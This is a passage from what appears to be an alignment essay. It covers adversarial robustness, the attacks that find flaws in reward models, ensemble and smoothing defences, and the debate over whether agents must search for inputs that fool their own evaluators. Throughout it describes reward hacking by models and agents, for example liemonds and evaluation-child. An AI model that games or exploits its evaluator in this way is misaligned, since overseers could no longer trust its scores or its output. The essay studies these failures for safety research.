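where θ stands for the network's weights, x for a training image, y for its label and L for the size of the network's error. S is the *threat model*, the set of changes δ that an attacker may make. For handwritten digits, they allowed any change that shifts no pixel by more than 0.3, on a scale from 0 for black to 1 for white. The inner maximum is the attacker's problem and the outer minimum is the designer's. If training brings the whole expression close to zero, hardly any image has an allowed change that fools the network.

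Nobody can calculate the inner maximum exactly for a deep network, so they approximated it with *projected gradient descent*. For the digits, it works like this:

1. Start from a random point within the allowed range around the image.
2. Calculate how the network's error changes with each pixel.
3. Move every pixel by 0.01 in whichever direction increases the error.
4. If a pixel is now more than 0.3 from its original value, move it back to that limit.
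5. Carry out steps 2 to 4 forty times, then train the network on the result with the original label.

Such a search could get stuck at a weak attack. To check, Mądry and colleagues restarted it 100,000 times from random points around each of several images, and it kept ending with errors of about the same size. They suspect that no attack using only gradients can do much better. A much larger error could still exist that following gradients wouldn't find.

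The strength of the attack used in training matters a great deal. In one experiment, copies of a large network were trained on the small photographs of CIFAR-10, and attacks could change each pixel by up to 8 on a brightness scale from 0 to 255. The table gives each network's accuracy.

| Training images | Unaltered images | One-step attack | 20-step attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 95.2% | 32.7% | 3.5% |
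| Altered in one step | 90.3% | 95.1% | 0.0% |
| Altered in several steps | 87.3% | 56.1% | 45.8% |

A single-step attack produces such a narrow set of changes that the network can learn to recognise them. The network in the second row did better on images altered this way than on unaltered ones, but it got every image wrong under the longer attack. An evaluator trained against a weak planner could fail in the same way when a stronger planner uses it.

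### Changes that people can read

The digit classifier did better, with 98.8% accuracy on unaltered digits and 89.3% under the strongest attack that Mądry and colleagues tried. By comparison, a one-step attack cut an ordinary network's accuracy from 99.2% to 6.4%.

The successful attacks also looked different. Attacks on an ordinary network add faint speckle that means nothing to a person. Attacks on the adversarially trained network, with changes of overall size 4, erased part of the loop of a 9 to make a 7 or a 4, or the left side of an 8 to make a 3. Mądry and colleagues thought that people would misread these digits too. *Ironing Out the Squiggles* takes them as a sign that the network sees the same digits as we do, although it also notes some leftover pixelated noise and warns against making too much of the result. The equivalent for an evaluator would be that the easiest way to raise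 the score for "diamond" is to make a diamond.

Other researchers then found much smaller changes that fooled the same network. In an example from *L2-Nonexpansive Neural Networks* (2018), a search for a change that would make the network classify a 0 as a 5 found one of size 4.4 after 1,000 steps and one of size 2.1 after 10,000. In *Attacking the Madry Defense Model with L1-based Adversarial Examples* (2017), Sharma and Chen dropped the limit of 0.3 per pixel and fooled the network with images that looked barely different from the originals.

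In *Towards the first adversarially robust neural network model on MNIST*, Schott, Rauber and colleagues (2018) ran many kinds of attack on each network and recorded the smallest change to each digit that made the network misclassify it. The table gives the median size of these changes for an ordinary network, the adversarially trained network, and a network they designed.

| Measure of the change | Ordinary | Adversarially trained | Schott and colleagues' design |
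|---|---|---|---|
| Largest change to any pixel | 0.08 | 0.34 | 0.23 |
| Overall size | 1.1 | 1.4 | 2.3 |
| Number of pixels changed | 9 | 4 | 22 |

Adversarial training quadrupled the network's robustness by the measure used in training, but hardly improved it when perturbations were measured by overall size, and reduced it when they were measured by the number of pixels changed. Mądry and colleagues had reported that the median perturbation needed to fool the network had an overall size above 5, but an attack that uses only the network's outputs, not its gradients, found a median of 1.4.

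The network's first layer may explain this. Mądry and colleagues found that it uses only 3 of its 32 filters, and that each of those compares single pixels with a threshold. This is a good defence for digits, because their pixels are nearly all black or white. But a pixel below the threshold has no effect on the output, so its gradient is zero and can't guide a gradient search. Schott and colleagues matched the median of 0.34 with an ordinary network that rounds every pixel to black or white. The readable changes were therefore only what one kind of search had found, and there were much smaller changes that mean little to a person.

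They also ran a test that is closer to a planner's search. Starting from random noise, they followed the gradient to raise the network's confidence that the image was a 1. Both the ordinary and the adversarially trained network became over 90% confident that unrecognisable images were 1s. Training on small changes to real digits had not protected the network against images very different from those digits.

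Their own design avoided this. It learns a separate image generator for each digit and classifies an image by how well each generator can reproduce it. If none can reproduce it well, the design moves towards giving all ten digits equal probability. An evaluator built this way would not give strange inputs high scores, but it would also discount good plans that differ from its examples, like the evaluator made of small bumps. A preliminary version of the design reached only 54% accuracy on CIFAR-10.

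### What an evaluator of plans would need

We can adapt the objective to the diamond-maker by replacing the classifier's error with the amount by which the evaluator overrates a plan:

min over θ of { max over p in P of [ E_θ(W(p)) − V(p) ] }.

Here P is the set of plans the planner can find. The evaluator also needs ordinary training on labelled plans, because otherwise it could satisfy this objective by giving every plan a very low score.

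Overrating plans is more dangerous than underrating them. Suppose the evaluator overrates no plan by more than u and underrates the best plan by at most v. The chosen plan scores at least as high as the best one, so its true value is at most u + v lower. The evaluator can therefore greatly underrate most strange plans without harming the choice, as long as it rates at least one very good plan accurately.

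Even so, designers would have to supply several things that are already available for images of digits. One is the threat model, the set of inputs that the evaluator must withstand. For an image, the limit "no pixel changes by more than 0.3" is easy to state and enforce, but for plans the set is everything the planner might consider, which depends on how capable its search is.

They would also need the true value of each plan that the search finds. A slightly altered image of a 3 is still a 3, so each adversarial example has the same label as the original image. But a small change to a plan for a diamond factory, such as a different furnace temperature, can decide whether the factory makes any diamonds. And if a plan resembles nothing in the training data, there is no original plan to take a value from.

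Labelling is also much more work for plans than for digits. The usual collection of digits has 60,000 training images, so each pass through it produces 60,000 new adversarial examples, none of which a person has to label. If a person had to spend a minute judging each one, a single pass would take 1,000 hours, and judging a plan for a factory takes much longer than a minute.

A reply to *Ironing Out the Squiggles* argues that none of this is available in the case that worries alignment researchers. If the "attacker" is a superintelligence optimising the universe, designers may have to assume it can do anything, so they have no threat model. They also can't assume that a situation close to a labelled one deserves the same label. They could ask people to label arbitrary situations, but that is slow and expensive, and people's judgements may have adversarial examples too. The same commenter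 suspects that adversarial training only patches symptoms, by making a network rely less on particular features, and concludes that we would first need to understand how to do philosophy well enough to extend human values to unfamiliar cases. Another participant replied that this looks unsolvable.

The objection holds for an unrestricted optimiser, but designers who choose the planner can restrict it. A planner that samples 1,000 plans from a known distribution, or a quantiliser over such a distribution, gives them a definite threat model, and they can run the same planner during training to find the plans that need labels. This protection fails when someone gives the planner a better search, as the CIFAR-10 network's protection did when the attack used twenty steps instead of one. Restricting the planner also does not fix the shortage of true labels.

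### A game with free labels

Designers of Go programs have everything that, according to the objection, designers lack. The rules define every legal move, the result of a game shows who was right, and a computer can easily play millions of games. In another reply to the essay, someone asked whether systems that learn by playing against themselves should therefore be free of such flaws. KataGo, a superhuman Go program trained mainly in this way, was given as a counterexample. Opponents can beat it by leading it to misjudge the safety of a ring-shaped group of stones until it is too late to save the group.

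*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean et al., 2024) examined three defences. The first added hand-built positions of this kind to the training data, the second alternated between training a new attacker and retraining the program against it, and the third used a network of a different design. Some stopped the known attacks, but newly trained attackers beat all three defences. Most of the reliable new attacks were variations on the same ring.

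This result is discouraging because the defenders knew the general form of the weakness and still could not remove it. Correct labels are evidently not enough if a network learns to handle its training examples without learning what they have in common. It is less clear how far this applies to plans. A Go program faces an opponent who is trying to beat it, whereas a planner's search need not be aimed at fooling its evaluator. However, someone who loses a game to a strange attack can play another, while a bad plan may do lasting harm.

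### Reward models and their own failures

For reward models, the true labels are people's judgements, which are expensive. *Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (Bukharin, Qian and colleagues, 2025) replaces these judgements with the disagreement between two reward models, a method called Adv-RM.

1. They choose a target reward model to attack and a second reward model for comparison, and put both sets of scores on the same scale.
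2. They train a language model to write answers that maximise the target's score minus about ten times the second model's score. If the target doesn't score an answer above its average for ordinary answers to the same question, the language model gets a much lower reward.
3. They keep the answers that the target rates above average and on which the two reward models disagree far more than usual.
4. They pair each of these with an ordinary answer that the target rates above average, and label the ordinary one as better.
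5. They add about 1,000 such pairs to the original data, train a new reward model from scratch, and attack that one in turn.

The attacking language model had 8 billion parameters, but it found flaws in three leading reward models, the largest of which had 340 billion. The table shows how often the judges agreed that the target had preferred the worse answer. The last column gives the human judges' verdicts on answers from ordinary over-optimisation, where a language model trains against the target for too long.

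| Target | People | DeepSeek-R1 | Llama 405B | People, ordinary over-optimisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork, 27 billion parameters | 100% | 99% | 99% | 20% |
| Llama-Nemotron, 70 billion | 83% | 71% | 24% | 24% |
| Nemotron, 340 billion | 79% | 76% | 82% | 18% |

The people judged only 50 pairs per method, so these percentages are rough. One language-model judge missed most of the bad answers that Llama-Nemotron had preferred, which shows the risk of using one learned evaluator to check another.

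Each target had its own weakness. Skywork gave high scores to answers that only repeated the question, Llama-Nemotron to long answers with gibberish in the middle, and the 340-billion-parameter model to answers without punctuation. The attacks on one Nemotron model did not work on the other, so these flaws seem less widely shared than those of image classifiers.

After two rounds, the attack stopped working on the new reward model. In experiments that used a gold reward model to measure true quality, like those of Gao and colleagues, language models trained against the new reward model reached a slightly higher peak in quality and lost much less of it afterwards. When Bukharin and colleagues trained on real preference data and used other models as judges, quality kept improving for two to three times as many steps as with an ordinary reward model. The procedure takes about three times as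 much computing. Adding many more than 1,000 adversarial pairs made the results worse, possibly because the pairs are too similar to one another.

The method assumes that a large disagreement means a bad answer. Bukharin and colleagues tested this and found a correlation of −0.70 between disagreement and the gold score for answers from the attacking language model, so the assumption mostly held. The method would wrongly label a brilliant but unusual answer as bad if only the target scored it highly, but this kind of pessimism is often harmless. A more serious limitation, which the researchers acknowledge, is that the search can't find flaws that both reward models share. So even though this attack failed after two rounds, a different one might succeed.

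Labels are cheaper still when an answer gets worse by construction. Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (2026), in *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*, corrupt a text by swapping characters, replacing tokens or inserting an unrelated sentence, and require that its score does not rise. If a text scores s and its corrupted version scores s′, the penalty is

max(0, s′ − s)².

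No one has to say how good either text is. A random edit might occasionally improve a text, but this must be rare.

Tamber and colleagues tested their networks with much longer searches than in training. Each attack could make up to 512 rounds of edits and tried 256 candidates per round, because weaker attacks made the networks look more robust than they were. Training against a single kind of attack often gave little protection against others. Training against several kinds could protect better against a given attack than training against that attack alone. They also report that language models trained with the more robust reward models exploited them less.

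Mathematics provides proper labels, at least for problems with worked solutions. In *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models*, Juneja, Nathani and Wang (2025) trained a reward model that judges each step of a solution. A second network, the generator, rewrites a correct step, and an automatic comparison with the reference solution determines whether the new step is still correct. The generator receives a reward of 1 for an error that the reward model accepts, 0 for an error that it catches, and −1 if the step is still correct. When the reward model guided other language models through mathematics problems, their accuracy was on average 3.4 percentage points higher than with the best earlier method, and 5.3 points higher on problems unlike the training set.

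That tests usefulness more than robustness, because the language models chose among at most five attempts per step, which is very little optimisation. The comparison may also reject a correct step that differs from the reference solution, and there is no reference solution for a plan that nobody has carried out.

### Penalising disagreement

Designers can also use disagreement between evaluators without retraining them. They train several evaluators from different starting points or on different parts of the data, and lower a plan's score when the evaluators disagree about it. According to *RewardUQ* (2026), such *ensembles* are the most common way to measure a reward model's uncertainty. Other methods estimate it from a single network, for example by measuring how much its weights could vary while still fitting the data, or by training it to predict a range instead of one score.

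The simplest rules take the ensemble's average score, its lowest score, or its average minus a penalty for the spread. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, show that these are all limits or approximations of one formula,

−β · log( average of e^(−r/β) ),

where r is the score from each member and β is the strength of the KL penalty. With a very large β, the formula gives the average, and as β approaches zero it gives the lowest score. In between, it is roughly the average minus the variance divided by 2β. The weaker the KL penalty, and therefore the harder the optimisation, the more pessimistic the designers should be.

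In an invented example, five evaluators each give an ordinary plan a score of 3. One of them has a flaw and scores a worthless plan at 20, while the other four score it at 0.

| Rule | Ordinary plan | Worthless plan |
|---|---|---|
| Average | 3 | 4 |
| Formula with β = 10 | 3 | 1.9 |
| Formula with β = 1 | 3 | 0.2 |
| Lowest score | 3 | 0 |

A planner that uses the average picks the worthless plan, but a planner that uses any of the other rules does not. The variance shortcut is unreliable here, since with β = 1 it gives the worthless plan a score of −28, far below any evaluator's score. If all five evaluators had the flaw, every rule would give the plan a score of 20. An ensemble, like a panel of human judges, corrects only the errors that its members do not share.

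This probably explains why the benefit is limited. Bukharin and colleagues report that several earlier studies found that ensembles slow the exploitation of reward models but do not prevent it. They also found almost no correlation (−0.05) between disagreement and the quality of ordinary answers. A penalty for disagreement therefore mostly adds noise until the search reaches strange answers. In their comparison, Adv-RM did at least as well as ensembles that used the average or subtracted the spread.

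The newest results differ on how much caution helps. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) discounts a reward both when the evaluator is unsure and when the people who labelled the data disagreed. It reports 93.6% fewer cases of an agent exploiting the reward, but the agent acts in a small grid world, where a search can reach few unusual states.

*Pessimism's Paradox* (2026) studies language models that first learn from a fixed set of comparisons and then continue to train against an ensemble of three small reward models. In its experiments, a stricter penalty in the first stage, which keeps the language model close to its starting point, led to more exploitation when the later training moved into unfamiliar answers. Developers usually assume that such a penalty makes the second stage safer. The result doesn't contradict the formula, because the penalty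 constrains the language model rather than the evaluator. But designers can't judge a safeguard only by its effect on the stage where they apply it.

### A guarantee from random noise

None of these methods proves that an evaluator is robust. *Randomised smoothing* does provide a proof, although only for small changes. It adds normally distributed noise with standard deviation σ to every pixel of an image, asks a classifier about many noisy copies, and returns the most common answer. If the most common answer has probability p_A and the next most common has p_B, then no change smaller than

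R = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

can alter the result. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter proved this in 2019 and showed that these two probabilities alone can't guarantee a larger radius.

Moving an image by a distance r moves the cloud of noisy copies by r. In the worst case, a flat boundary separates the copies that get answer A from the rest, and the cloud moves perpendicular to that boundary, away from the A side. The probability of A then falls to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − r/σ), and the runner-up's probability rises to at most Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_B) + r/σ). These two values are equal when r = R.

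With σ = 0.5, p_A = 0.99 and p_B = 0.01, the radius is 0.25 × (2.33 + 2.33), or about 1.16. Two typical ImageNet photographs are about 130 apart. Even if 100,000 noisy copies all get the same answer, the radius established with 99.9% confidence is only about 1.9. The noise is also far larger than the change it protects against. In a colour image 224 pixels on a side, noise with σ = 0.5 moves the image by about 194, which is more than the distance between two typical photographs.

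We can smooth an evaluator in the same way by averaging its score over noisy versions of each input. If the original score lies between 0 and 1, the smoothed score can't rise from 0.01 to 0.99 over a distance of less than 2.33. This removes spikes, where an input scores highly only if every detail is exactly right. But like any limit on steepness, smoothing still allows very different inputs to have very different scores, so a broad region of false diamonds could keep its high score.

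Designers would also have to decide what counts as a small random change to a plan. Adding noise to the furnace temperature makes sense, but replacing random words in a contract may make a good plan useless. The average would then favour plans that still work after random changes, which is only sometimes desirable.

### Progress on images

In 2017, Mądry and colleagues reached 46% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under attacks that could change each pixel value by up to 8 out of 255. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024), Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues reached about 74% against a stronger set of attacks with the same limit. They also measured how robustness grows with network size and with the amount and quality of training data. They predict that accuracy under attack will level off at around 90%, compared with close to 100% on unaltered images.

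That limit may come from the test rather than the networks. People also misjudged many of the altered images that fooled the best network, and Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that human accuracy would level off near 90% too. Some of the allowed changes apparently alter what a small picture shows, so its original label is no longer correct. If so, the usual threat model produces wrongly labeled images even from the simplest photographs, and a network could score 100% only by disagreeing with people.

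*Ensemble Everything Everywhere* (2024) proposed showing a classifier several versions of an image at different resolutions, with added noise, and combining the answers from several of the network's layers. The paper claimed that, without adversarial training, this method matched or beat the best existing robustness results with a hundredth to a thousandth of the computing. Attacks on the classifier also changed images in ways that people could recognise as the intended category.

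Later in 2024, a group that included Nicholas Carlini and Florian Tramèr, who are known for breaking such defences, re-examined this one. They found that the noise and the way of combining answers hid the gradients that attackers normally follow. When they used standard methods to get around this, most of the claimed robustness disappeared. As with the digit classifier, some adversarial changes were readable to people, but smaller, unreadable ones still worked.

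In experiments by Gaziv and colleagues, attacks designed on adversarially trained networks also changed what people saw, which is better evidence that these networks agree with people. But those attacks stayed within a size of 30, and nobody has shown that the agreement extends to an unlimited search.

### The 2018 disagreement

In 2018, Yudkowsky said that he and Christiano disagreed on two critical points, one of which was how easy it is to make machine learning robust. *Ironing Out the Squiggles* reproduces the exchange. Yudkowsky expected gradient descent to leave "weird squiggles" in whatever a network learns from human labels, so that some special inputs would look typical of the training data but the network would not label them as people intended. He predicted that when people tried to build artificial general intelligence (AGI) with machine learning, every competitive training method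 would leave squiggles that a powerful intelligence could find. He also argued that any process strong enough to reproduce human judgement in full detail would be too powerful for its designers to treat as a neutral tool.

Christiano's more hopeful guess about large networks with plenty of data applied only to perturbations of natural images. He asked whether Yudkowsky wanted to predict the opposite.

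The steady rise from 46% to 74% on CIFAR-10 supports Christiano's view, as does the finding that larger networks gain more from adversarial training. If people also misclassify many of the images that still fool the best network, part of the remaining gap isn't a squiggle. The essay's author, who claims no expertise, leans the same way because of Gaziv and colleagues' results, and expects better and perhaps more expensive methods to remove most adversarial examples.

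Most of the evidence for Yudkowsky's view comes from wider searches. The adversarially trained digit classifier confidently recognised a digit in noise, and retrained Go programs lost to new versions of an attack that their designers already understood. His prediction also concerns the time when developers are trying to build AGI. They were already trying in 2025, when Bukharin and colleagues found gross flaws in three leading reward models. The attacker was far smaller than most of its targets, so finding the flaws did not take a powerful intelligence. The flaws may not be permanent, since two rounds of retraining defeated the same attack on a smaller reward model, but Yudkowsky's prediction has held so far.

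The two predictions are compatible, because a network's resistance to small changes doesn't determine which input it scores highest. Yudkowsky's claim is the relevant one for a planner that searches without a distance limit, and experiments on small changes can't confirm or refute it.

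## Whether an agent must seek inputs that fool its own evaluator

If designers can't make an evaluator withstand an unlimited search, they could try to build an agent that never runs such a search. In 2022, the alignment researchers Alex Turner and Garrett Baker argued that an agent looks for its evaluator's flaws only if its designers give it the wrong kind of aim. Critics replied that every capable agent must select its plans somehow, and that a different aim may only change where the selection goes wrong.

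Turner calls the aim he objects to *grader-optimisation*. A grader-optimiser is an agent whose main or only aim is a high output from an evaluator. Someone who thinks of five ways to spend the day with his brother and picks the one that sounds most fun has used an evaluator, but he isn't a grader-optimiser, because he wants a good day. He would be one if his only goal were to find the plan he would rate most fun. The term also doesn't cover developers who score an agent's behaviour during training. The scores shape the agent's aims, but a high score need not be one of them.

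### Two children

The argument begins with a mother whose child misbehaves at school. Suppose she can make him care either about doing whatever she would *evaluate* as working hard and behaving well, or about actually working hard and behaving well. Turner and Baker call the first child evaluation-child and the second value-child.

Evaluation-child has a mental model of his mother. For each plan, the model predicts the consequences, rates the hard work and the good behaviour, and adds the two ratings. He then carries out the plan with the highest total. At first he behaves like value-child, but as he gets cleverer, he learns that his mother has a crush on the gym teacher and, without noticing, slightly overrates any plan that puts her son near him. Evaluation-child begins to work a little less and spend more time near the gym teacher. Once he is clever enough to study her judgement in detail,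 he finds that if he writes certain scribbles on a blackboard and tilts his head at 63 degrees, his model of her returns a rating of ten million instead of the usual eight or nine.

Value-child may be just as able to discover this, but he has no use for the scribbles because they involve no hard work. In Turner's account of the child's first morning at school, his friends are talking about a video game. He predicts that the conversation will make him daydream about the game in maths class and learn less, so he makes an excuse and walks away. He compares two courses of action but doesn't search for the plan he would rate most highly.

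The story shows that the two aims differ and that the second is possible, since some people care about working hard. It doesn't show how to produce an agent like value-child, because the mother gets him simply by choosing. When Wei Dai asked how anyone would do this, Turner suggested rewarding the child with sweets and praise when he works hard, and explaining what the rewards are for. That is ordinary training, with the usual risk that the child learns to care about something that merely accompanies hard work.

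### Why Turner and Baker gave up on better evaluators

Turner and Baker noticed that the problem seems no easier for simple goals. They expect that a superintelligent planner with a large space of real-world plans would exploit any evaluator for making diamonds, petting dogs, moving a single strawberry or even playing noughts and crosses. They infer from this expectation, without experimental evidence, that the difficulty comes from the design rather than the goal.

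Turner and Baker think a planner that knows how its evaluator works and aims only for a high score can design plans around the evaluator's weaknesses. They think this defeats the common hope that evaluators can keep up because judging a plan is easier than inventing one. Making both more intelligent doesn't help, because a more intelligent planner also understands the evaluator better. Turner was about 95% confident that developers will not train an evaluator that is secure against an equally intelligent planner, and about 90% confident that they will not train one that is secure against a somewhat less intelligent planner.

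They reject several repairs for similar reasons. Designers could penalise the planner for thinking about the evaluator's flaws, but they would have to read its thoughts, and the detector would have flaws too. Designers could also cap the score at 1 so that some good plans reach the maximum, but many bad plans might reach it as well.

A search can't exploit an evaluator that gives 1 to a single plan, such as sitting on a chair and chewing gum in one exact way, and 0 to everything else. But its designers had to know that plan in advance. Turner's claim is about evaluators that must recognise good plans their designers could not have specified.

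Turner and Baker also think the design is wasteful, because designers spend resources on a search for ways to fool the evaluator and then spend more on defences against that search. They compare this to building a toaster with a heating element and then adding a tiny refrigerator to cool the toast.

One critic answered that an evaluator only has to be good enough that its particular planner can't find the remaining errors. The critic would show the evaluator all of the reasoning behind a plan, and perhaps the planner's whole training history, along with the plan itself. If a plan says to synthesise a certain DNA sequence and release it into a pond, for example, the sequence alone reveals little about the purpose, but the reasoning might reveal a lot. The evaluator could also reject any plan that made the planner much more intelligent without improving the evaluator to match.

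For current evaluators, the evidence favours Turner and Baker, since a small language model found gross flaws in much larger reward models. But those reward models scored only finished answers, so this result doesn't test the critic's proposal.

### Diamonds and liemonds

In a later online exchange, someone asked why safety should require robustness against an adversary if nobody is attacking the system. One participant, here called the sceptic, answered that the agent's own planning is the attack. In the sceptic's example, the agent uses a value network as its evaluator and takes the action whose predicted result scores highest. If the network scores some results far too high, this procedure is already searching for them, even though nobody designed it to.

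The sceptic invented *liemonds* to illustrate this. These are fake diamonds that the agent's value function can't distinguish from real ones. Like Yudkowsky's molecular smiley-faces, they have the advantage of taking far fewer resources to make. If the agent could make either 100 diamonds or 10,000 liemonds with the same resources, the liemonds would score a hundred times as much.

A defender of Turner and Baker's view replied that a reflective agent chooses its thoughts as well as its actions. The agent uses planning as a general tool for goals such as "find out how to make diamonds", and has no reason to use it for the goal "find whatever my value function scores highest". Training rewarded the agent for obtaining diamonds, which strengthened the habits of thought that lead to them. Making liemonds takes a different process, and the agent won't make them by accident while trying to make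 diamonds. When it wants to know more, it will study geology or ask a jeweller, and what it learns will mostly be about real diamonds.

The sceptic thought that this agent was not very intelligent, because a capable planner has ideas that played no part in its training. For example, someone who values saving lives might consider uploading people into a pleasant computer simulation. Everyone whose life this person had valued until then had a body and genes, and a simulated person achieves nothing by evolution's standard. People can still think of the plan, and some would count it as saving lives. The sceptic expected an intelligent diamond-maker to come up with the idea of liemonds in the same way.

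They also disagreed about which habits training would strengthen. The sceptic imagined an agent that finds a new flaw every 100 training steps and exploits it for 50 steps, until human labels correct the value network. The habit of trying strange tricks would then get reinforced half the time, and nothing would directly penalize it, because the labels change only the value network. The defender answered that the habit of making diamonds gets reinforced throughout, so the tricks would gradually lose influence. Neither cited a measurement, and the outcome probably depends on how the training method divides credit between habits.

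They did agree about one design. It selects a whole future history h with a probability proportional to

e^(U(h)/T),

where U(h) is the evaluator's score and T is a small number. This is the optimum under a KL penalty, with T in place of β and all histories equally likely beforehand. If a history full of liemonds scores 20, a good diamond history scores 5 and T is 1, the agent is about 3.3 million times as likely to select the liemonds. Both participants accepted that this agent needs an evaluator without exploitable flaws. The defender doubted that any competent agent would work this way, because it would have to weigh an astronomical number of histories. The sceptic replied that a program can sometimes do the calculation efficiently without listing them all, and that a trained network could approximate it.

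The defender's alternative was to sample from a generator that has learned what worked in the past. The defender bet that if someone drew 10,000 images from a face generator and kept the five that a fragile face classifier scored highest, all five would still be faces. The sceptic agreed. Picking one image out of 10,000 takes about 13 bits of selection, which is safe if getting an adversarial image from the generator would take more than that. The defender's method is close to a quantiliser that chooses from the top 0.05%, so by this stage the two mostly disagreed about how much selection a capable agent needs.

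Experiments on simulated planners support the sceptic's view of agents whose designers build in a direct search. The gradient planner that Agrawal and colleagues tested exploited prediction errors although it had no goal of cheating. Its engineers had programmed the search, so the planner could not choose to search differently. The defender's claim is about agents that can choose how they search, and the exchange includes no experiment on such an agent.

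### What an agent can notice about its own planning

A commenter on Turner and Baker's argument imagined the maximising agent as a computer program. For every plan X, the program predicts the result of carrying out X, but it never predicts the result of choosing its plans by some method Y. An agent that also predicted the results of different methods would foresee that a search through all possible plans is likely to end with one that fools its evaluator, so it would use another method.

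In the constructed example of rare flawed plans, if this agent compares search methods by the expected *true value* of the winning plan, it will prefer searching 1,000 plans, which gives 2.07, to searching 100,000, which gives 0. If it compares them by expected *score*, it will prefer the wider search, which gives 20 rather than 6.1. Thinking about search methods therefore helps only if the agent has some way to tell true value from score.

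An agent can foresee some of the errors its evaluator would make and avoid the inputs that cause them. A person who wants a million dollars won't pay a hypnotist to convince him that he has it, because he can see in advance that he would still be poor. An agent can likewise avoid thinking about arguments designed to manipulate it, if it expects to regret being persuaded. It can also test a prediction before relying on it.

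Turner accepts that even value-child can fall for adversarial inputs, including some it generates itself. He describes an agent that likes luxury and considers buying a golden laptop. Its liking for luxury leads it to focus on how the purchase will stimulate the economy, which appeals to its altruism. In people, we call this motivated reasoning. An agent may learn to notice it, because it can check the proposal against its other values.

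Counterfeit money is a harder case. Suppose an agent's concept of money after training includes good counterfeits, and further thought doesn't change this. The agent can then correctly predict a future in which it owns a million counterfeit dollars, and sincerely value that future. Its designers didn't want this outcome, but the agent has made no mistake that it could discover by examining its own planning. Liemonds are a problem of this kind if the agent's considered concept of a diamond includes them.

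One critic gave an example between these extremes. An AI that values diamonds thinks of a cheaper manufacturing process that leaves some impurities in the stones. It runs so many factories that even a saving of 0.001% is large. It doesn't know how much impurity a diamond can contain, so it studies its own concept of a diamond. The critic asked how this differs from grader-optimisation, since the agent keeps thinking of ways to save money that produce borderline diamonds, and has to keep protecting its concept from them. Turner replied that an agent that values diamonds wants to avoid errors, while a grader-optimiser wants to find them. The critic then asked what makes something an error. The agent can only be in error if it has some standard beyond its current concept, and a grader-optimiser could have such a standard too.

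This exchange suggests that it helps if an agent treats its current concept as a guess. An agent that wants "diamonds, whatever those turn out to be" has a reason to find out that liemonds don't count. The defender in the liemond exchange assumed something similar, expecting the agent to investigate what its concept refers to. But training would also have to produce this attitude and make the agent investigate the right thing. An agent that asks what its past rewards had in common may get a different answer from one that asks what people mean by "diamond".

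### When the value itself is wrong

Another objection involves the differences between the programmer's, the evaluator's and the AI's concepts of a diamond. A grader-optimiser exploits the difference between the programmer's concept and the evaluator's. If the programmer instead tries to instil the value directly, the AI pursues diamonds as *it* understands them, and its concept may still differ from the programmer's. The programmer may then end up with a warehouse of liemonds even though no part of the AI is trying to fool another, because the AI regards making liemonds as a clever way to make diamonds.

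The critic who described the impure diamonds made the same point with a third child, almost-value-child. His mother tries to make him value hard work, but he comes to value challenges instead, so he enrols in harder and harder courses and his grades keep falling. A diamond-maker's trainers could make similar mistakes. If a plan produces only pictures of diamonds and they reward it because they mistake the pictures for real stones, they strengthen the agent's interest in pictures. If they reward the thought "this will make pretty, transparent rocks", the agent may later fill the universe with clear quartz.

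An evaluator's flaws can also get into an agent through training. Suppose the evaluator overrates blue diamonds. Each update then pushes the agent a little harder towards blue ones, making it sensitive to blueness. If it later finds a bucket of blue paint, it may start painting diamonds. Training methods that pass on more detail about the evaluator also tend to learn faster.

In this way, some of the language models that Wang and colleagues trained inherited a habit of inventing details. A trained model doesn't need to use the reward model or want a high reward to keep this habit. Removing the evaluator after training therefore doesn't remove the effects of its errors.

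Turner's main reply is that values don't have to be perfect. He thinks of a value as a collection of learned influences on decisions, such as "if a plan could easily include more diamonds, change it so that it does". An agent without this influence would miss some opportunities but would still make diamonds. He also imagines two people who are fanatical about diamonds, one preferring pink stones and the other white. He expects that both would make diamonds if they became superintelligent. An AI that wanted high *evaluations* of diamond-making would not, because it would want something other than diamonds.

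The critic agreed that losing one influence does little harm, but worried that the agent's whole value might point at pictures or quartz instead of diamonds. The agent would then pursue those as capably as it would have pursued diamonds. Another critic noted that an evaluator can also lose parts with little harm. If it grades a plan by comparing it with a billion stored patterns and averaging the results, deleting a few patterns makes hardly any difference.

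The pink and white diamonds show that some errors in a value are harmless, but so are some errors in an evaluator, such as adding the same amount to every score. In both designs, it matters what the agent makes when it gets what it wants most. The pink-diamond fanatic makes diamonds, and the quartz-maker doesn't. Turner is right that not every imperfect value leads to disaster, but we can't infer from this which imperfections training will produce.

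One clear advantage of instilling a value is that the trainers have to judge only what the agent does during training. An evaluator that the agent tries to satisfy has to judge every plan the agent invents, even after the agent becomes more intelligent than its trainers. The critic replied that a good value may not survive that growth either. If people could edit their own brains, some would probably ruin themselves through carelessness. An agent that can change itself must be cautious enough to foresee how a change would affect its values, and designers would have to instil this caution under either design.

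Both sides expect training to produce mostly agents with direct goals and few true grader-optimisers. The critic thinks this makes the dispute less important in practice, since better methods of judging an agent's behaviour would help trainers notice a value that is slightly wrong. Turner thinks the distinction should lead researchers to work less on evaluators that no planner can exploit and more on how rewards change what a network does.

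### Choosing among only a few plans

People seldom compare more than a few plans. Turner says he usually considers at most three, and that most of the work is deciding what to think about next. A search over three plans seems too small to find rare flaws in the evaluator.

But the three plans aren't random, so something must already have selected them. Suppose each was the highest-rated in a search through 3,333 others that the agent didn't notice. The agent would be aware of considering only three plans, but its final choice would be the highest-rated of about 10,000. In the constructed example, the highest-rated of 10,000 plans is worthless 63% of the time.

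Whether the hidden selection is dangerous depends on which ideas it favours. If it favours ideas that led to real diamonds in the past, flawed plans have no special advantage, at least when someone noticed that they produced no diamonds. If it favours ideas that the evaluator scores highly, it has the same weakness as an open search. We can learn little about which kind of selection an agent uses by counting the plans it consciously compares.

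Wei Dai pointed out that people also get into trouble by thinking. Each person has the kind of values Turner recommends and searches only a little, but across a whole society that much searching regularly produces cults and destructive ideologies. An AI as capable as a society might have to do as much thinking as one and come across as many dangerous ideas. Turner answered that in most of these cases somebody was promoting the ideas to win followers, though after the exchange he thought dangerous ideas were more common than he had before.

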